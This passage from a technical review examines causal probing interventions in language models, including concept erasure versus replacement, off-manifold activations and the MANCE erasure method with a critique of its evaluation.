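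Later layers can also rebuild the removed concept. Elazar and colleagues found this for part of speech in BERT, and *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar case in Pythia-70M. Projecting out a direction that marked memorised text lowered the signal at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal had partly recovered two layers later, and the model still recited the text.

Compensation makes a clamped run harder to interpret in two ways. If a backup neuron rises above its usual range to make up for the erased concept, the clamp holds it down and accuracy falls further. HPC would be high even though the out-of-range activity was helping the model answer correctly. If clamping instead damages a neuron that the model uses, later layers may repair the damage and make the clamped activity look unimportant. Liu and Chen acknowledge this limitation of their test. It matters most for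 the Qwen2.5-7B candidates because they have no planted pathway to switch off as a check.

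## Changing the intervention so that activations stay closer to natural ones

An experimenter who suspects that unnatural states caused the damage can also change the edit. One way is to give the concept another natural value instead of removing it. Another is to remove the concept but move each state only in directions in which nearby natural states vary.

### What replacement tests

Replacing singular with plural tests whether the model's output depends on which value a state carries, while erasing grammatical number tests how well the model does when the state carries neither. The two tests can give different results. In the four-point network from the first section, reversing the sign of x₁ never changes the output, but erasing the sign halves the accuracy.

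Replacing a coordinate's value can also reveal that a model uses the coordinate when erasing it does not. Suppose a model stores a subject's number in two coordinates, a and b, which are both 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and chooses the verb by the sign of a + b. Setting a to zero never changes that sign, so erasing a suggests that the model doesn't use it. Replacing a with −a makes the sum zero, and the model no longer prefers either verb.

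When there are two possible answers, replacement also allows a more specific prediction. General damage to the model should push accuracy towards 50%, but if the model uses grammatical number, replacing singular with plural should push accuracy towards 0%, because the model will choose the verb that fits the new number.

However, replacement needs a target value. Eighteen part-of-speech tags give 306 ordered pairs, and turning nouns into verbs may affect the model differently from turning nouns into determiners. Someone who wants a single figure for how much the model relies on part of speech has to decide how to weight the pairs.

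### Removal and replacement in BERT

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compared the two kinds of edit on subject–verb agreement. When the verb is masked in a sentence such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits changed the number of the subject, "boy", in the hidden state at the verb's position, and were supposed to leave the number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged.

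The paper scored the edits with validation probes, which it trained on separate natural states. Let P be a probe's probabilities for the target concept after the edit, and P* the ideal probabilities. The total variation distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The completeness of an edit is

replacement: 1 − δ(P, P*), where P* gives the new value a probability of 1,
removal: 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P, P*), where P* gives all k values equal probability.

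Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the probe's probabilities for the other noun's number, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. The table shows results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
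| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most direct because both use the same classifiers. INLP sets the state's components along the classifiers' directions to zero, while AlterRep moves the state to the other side of each classifier's boundary. The three nonlinear methods follow the gradient of a small neural network towards the new value. They were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

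At most settings, AlterRep also lowered BERT's accuracy from 98.62% to nearly zero. We would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number, and an edit that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to cause it.

The low completeness of INLP and RLACE is harder to interpret. For a two-valued concept, a completeness of 0.33 corresponds to a probe that gives one value a probability of about 83%. A probe could favour singular this strongly for every erased state, in which case its predictions would contain no information about the original number. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* considers a similar explanation, that the probes never saw a state like the erased ones in training because every English noun has a number. The paper concludes that the problem probably lies in removal itself rather than in these two methods.

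But if that is right, completeness partly measures how a probe responds to unfamiliar states, so it isn't a fair measure of how much of the concept remains. The test is also easier for replacement, because pushing a state far beyond the boundary tends to make a probe more confident. AlterRep's perfect score therefore doesn't show that the states it produces resemble those of natural plurals.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

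A replacement value can be natural by itself and still not fit the rest of the state. In the earlier example of two coordinates with correlation 0.9, mean projection turned (2, 2) into (0, 2) and raised the squared Mahalanobis distance from 4.2 to 21.1. Replacing the first coordinate with −2, which is as common as 2, gives (−2, 2) and a squared distance of 80, so replacement produces a much less natural state than removal here.

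Grant and colleagues prove that if natural states fill a convex region, swapping coordinates between them can produce a state outside it unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, in a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

The resulting state can also mislead the experimenter about what the model uses. In another of their examples, the sign of

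y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

determines the answer, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so those two coordinates cancel. Take the natural state (1, 1, 1, 1), for which y is 1, and replace h₂ with the 3 from another natural state, (3, 3, −1, −1). Now y is −1 and the answer flips, although h₂ never affects the answer on natural inputs unless h₁ changes with it. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

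One remedy is to move the whole state so that one class takes on the mean and covariance of another. Suppose the source class has mean μ_s and covariance Σ_s, and the target class has μ_t and Σ_t. The map is

h' = μ_t + A(h − μ_s), with AΣ_sAᵀ = Σ_t.

If Σ_s has an inverse, the choice of A with the smallest average squared displacement is

A = Σ_s^(−½)(Σ_s^½ Σ_t Σ_s^½)^½ Σ_s^(−½).

Matching the covariance matters when the classes differ in spread. Suppose verbs have mean 4 and standard deviation 3 along some direction, while nouns have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Matching only the means turns a verb at 10 into a noun at 6, which is six standard deviations from the noun mean. Matching the spread as well turns it into a noun at 2. The map can still put states in a gap between clusters.

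The same statistics are useful for erasure. After applying LEACE, Avitan and colleagues also project out the two directions in which the class variances differ most. To find these directions, they take the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices and choose the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. They describe this as a special case of a method from *Representation Surgery* by Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024).

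Averaged over 13 language models, the extra projection lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy on sycophancy from 69.3% to 56.3%, close to the 56.0% achieved by always guessing the most common label. On gender, it lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 68.7%, still well above the 53.9% from guessing the most common label. As written, the projection passes through the origin, so it can remove part of the mean that LEACE is designed to preserve.

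### Training replacements to land near natural states

Grant and colleagues build closeness to natural states into the training of DAS. For each swap of a variable's value, they collect natural states that already have the values the edited state should have. They average these into a target c, called the counterfactual latent vector. The extra loss for an edited state ĥ is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ ĥᵀc / (‖ĥ‖‖c‖).

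The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The full training loss adds a weighted L_CL to the usual DAS loss, which rewards the intended change in the model's answer.

In the 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance (EMD) between edited and natural states, while the success rate stayed the same or rose slightly. Few inputs in the original dataset had the required combinations of values, so the researchers generated a suitable one for every swap.

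A second version applies the loss only within the learned subspaces and drops the reward for changing the answer. This version reduced EMD from 0.032 to 0.007 in the small synthetic network described earlier. It also transferred better to classes outside the training set. But the practical gain may be small. Across training runs, accuracy on the new classes fell by 0.34 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in EMD, so reducing EMD by 0.025 would correspond to a gain of less than one point.

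Averaging can also produce an unnatural target. In the four-point network, the natural states with x₁ = 1 are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their average, (1, 0), never occurs. The method doesn't work for erasure, because to erase part of speech an experimenter would have to average natural states that have no part of speech, and there are none.

### How MANCE constrains an erasure

Avitan and colleagues base MANCE on the hypothesis that if two edits remove a concept equally well, the one that stays on the manifold of natural states will preserve other concepts better. For a two-valued concept, MANCE works as follows:

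1. Store a bank of natural states. For each state x to edit, find its k nearest neighbours in the bank.
2. Subtract the neighbours' mean and use PCA to find the main directions in which they vary. These directions form the columns of a matrix B, and their singular values σ measure how far the neighbours spread along each one.
3. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept and compute the gradient of its output at x, scaled to length one. Call it u.
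4. Project u onto the local directions and give more weight to those with more variation: v = B diag(σ)Bᵀu. Divide v by its length to get û.
5. Move the state to x' = x − λ(ûᵀx)û, where λ is the smaller of 64 and 0.1R / |ûᵀx|, and R is the average distance from x to its k neighbours.
6. Repeat for 60 rounds, finding new neighbours and directions each time and retraining the probe every eight rounds.

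Each step has length 0.1R unless the limit of 64 applies. The full version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and the covariance projection before the first round.

### Where the estimated manifold can mislead

The cap limits each step but not the total distance. If R is the neighbourhood radius, sixty steps of 0.1R could add up to 6R. R is also measured from the state's current position, so the steps can get longer once the state has drifted away from natural ones.

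Moving along local directions doesn't keep a state on a curved manifold either. Suppose natural states lie on a circle of radius 1 and each step has length 0.1. A step along the tangent is perpendicular to the radius, so it adds 0.01 to the squared distance from the centre. After 60 steps the squared distance is 1.6, which puts the state 1.26 from the centre. Nothing in the update moves the state back towards the circle, so if LEACE or the covariance projection has already moved a state off the manifold, the later steps may not return it.

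Local directions can also lead a state into a gap between natural states. Suppose natural states form tight clusters around the four points (±1, ±1), and many other coordinates are constant. PCA prevents MANCE from changing the constant coordinates, but x₁ varies slightly within each cluster, so MANCE can move a state along it. Once a state has left its cluster, R is roughly its distance from the cluster, and this distance grows by about 10% per round. After about 25 rounds, a state that started 0.1 units away would be 1 unit away, midway between clusters, where the unit g ruins the output even though every step satisfied both constraints.

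The constraint's effect also depends on the number of local directions, which MANCE sets from an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension. That estimate was 34 to 53 for sycophancy but 365 to 461 for gender. A constraint that allows several hundred directions may exclude little, and Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that MANCE's advantage should shrink as the intrinsic dimension approaches the dimension of the whole space.

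### Results in 119 settings

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 39 text settings and 80 image settings. The text settings combined 13 language models with three concepts, each with a control concept that the edit should preserve, such as profession for gender. The image settings used 40 facial attributes, each tested once with the five attributes most correlated with it as controls and once with the five least correlated.

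They measured leakage as how much more accurate a new nonlinear probe was than always guessing the most common label. They also set limits on how far accuracy on the control concepts could fall. For each limit, they reported the round with the least leakage among those that met it, and left out settings where no round did.

To test the value of the constraint, they compared MANCE++ with AmbCE++, which starts from the same LEACE and covariance projections but follows the full gradient. These are the text results, with the number of settings that met each limit in brackets:

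| Limit on control damage | MANCE++ leakage | AmbCE++ leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

LEACE alone left 18.6 points at the 3-point limit. In the image settings at the same limit, MANCE++ left 0.0 points over all 40 attributes with weakly correlated controls, and AmbCE++ left 2.9 over 39. With strongly correlated controls, MANCE++ left 2.6 points over 34 attributes and AmbCE++ left 7.4 over 20. When the target was whether a face was male and the controls included lipstick and heavy make-up, MANCE++ left 37.3 points, the same as LEACE alone.

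### Whether the comparison with AmbCE++ is fair

AmbCE++ uses λ = 29.31 for every state, which is the average λ that MANCE++ used on text. The methods still differ in more than the direction of the step, contrary to what Avitan and colleagues argue. AmbCE++ also lacks MANCE++'s cap on how far each state moves, and using the same average λ doesn't make the movements equal.

Suppose two states have components of 0.01 and 1 along the edit direction, and the cap allows each to move by 0.3. MANCE uses λ = 30 for the first and λ = 0.3 for the second. Applying the average, λ = 15.15, to both would move the first by 0.15 and the second by 15.15. The average movement would be 7.65, about 25 times the cap. MANCE's appendix explains that a single global step size moves states by very different distances in different models.

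A λ above 1 also overshoots zero. If AmbCE++ uses the same update formula as MANCE, a λ of 29.31 turns a component c into −28.31c, so even a small concept component would change sign and become about 28 times as large.

The results for Mistral-7B on sycophancy fit this account. LEACE and the covariance projection had already reduced leakage to 0.0 points, but the best round of AmbCE++ within the 3-point limit left 36.7 points. An edit computed from the state alone can make a weak trace of the concept easier for a probe to find, even though it can't create information about the concept. On safety, where the large steps apparently did less harm, AmbCE++ came within about one point of chance in most of the 13 models.

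The comparison therefore shows that the complete MANCE++ procedure works better than this unconstrained version, but not how much of the gain comes from projecting onto local directions. A fairer control would follow the full gradient but move each state by the same 0.1R.

### What the MANCE experiments leave untested

The experiments, including those in the appendices, don't put edited states back into the model, so they don't show whether MANCE damages the model's behaviour less than LEACE does. They also don't measure how far the edited states lie from natural ones. In the image settings, the edits apply to the image encoder's final pooled output, so there is hardly any later computation for an unnatural state to affect.

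The leakage figures also depend on a fairly weak probe. The probe that measures leakage has 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps, while the probe that guides the edits has 512 and trains for 800. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the smaller probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, the same as always guessing the most common label. It scored 60.6% after the covariance projection removed further directions. Removing directions can't add information, so the smaller probe must have missed gender information that remained after LEACE.

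The choice of round also favours iterative methods. Avitan and colleagues picked the best of up to 60 rounds using the test examples, whereas LEACE produces only one result. Selecting the round on separate data would remove this advantage.

Preserving the control concepts is only indirect evidence that an edited state is natural. A newly trained probe could recover profession from an edited state even if that state activates a hidden pathway in the original model.

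Even an intervention that measurably reduces the distance from natural activations could still activate hidden pathways. Suppose that natural values of x range from −1 to 1 and a later unit computes 100 × ReLU(x − 1). Moving x from 1 to 1.05 raises the unit's output to 5, while moving x from 1 to −1, which is 40 times as far, leaves it at zero. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller shift reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

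A direct test would insert states from LEACE, MANCE and a full-gradient edit with equal step lengths into the same layer. It would then compare the model's loss at rounds where the same strong probe recovers the concept equally well, and check later layers for activity outside its natural range. MANCE's states keep the original number of dimensions, so they can be inserted this way, but producing them is slow. For gender in Qwen2.5-1.5B, fitting and applying MANCE++ took 475 seconds, compared with 3.7 for LEACE, and each new state needs its own search for neighbours.
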